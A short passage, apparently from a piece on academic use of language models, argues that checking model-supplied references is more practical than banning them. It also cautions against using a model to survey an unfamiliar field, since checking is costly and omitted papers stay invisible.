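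For references, a requirement to check is therefore more practical than a ban. The evidence supports more caution about using a model to survey a field the author does not know, because an adequate check takes much of the time the model was meant to save and still cannot show which papers the model left out.
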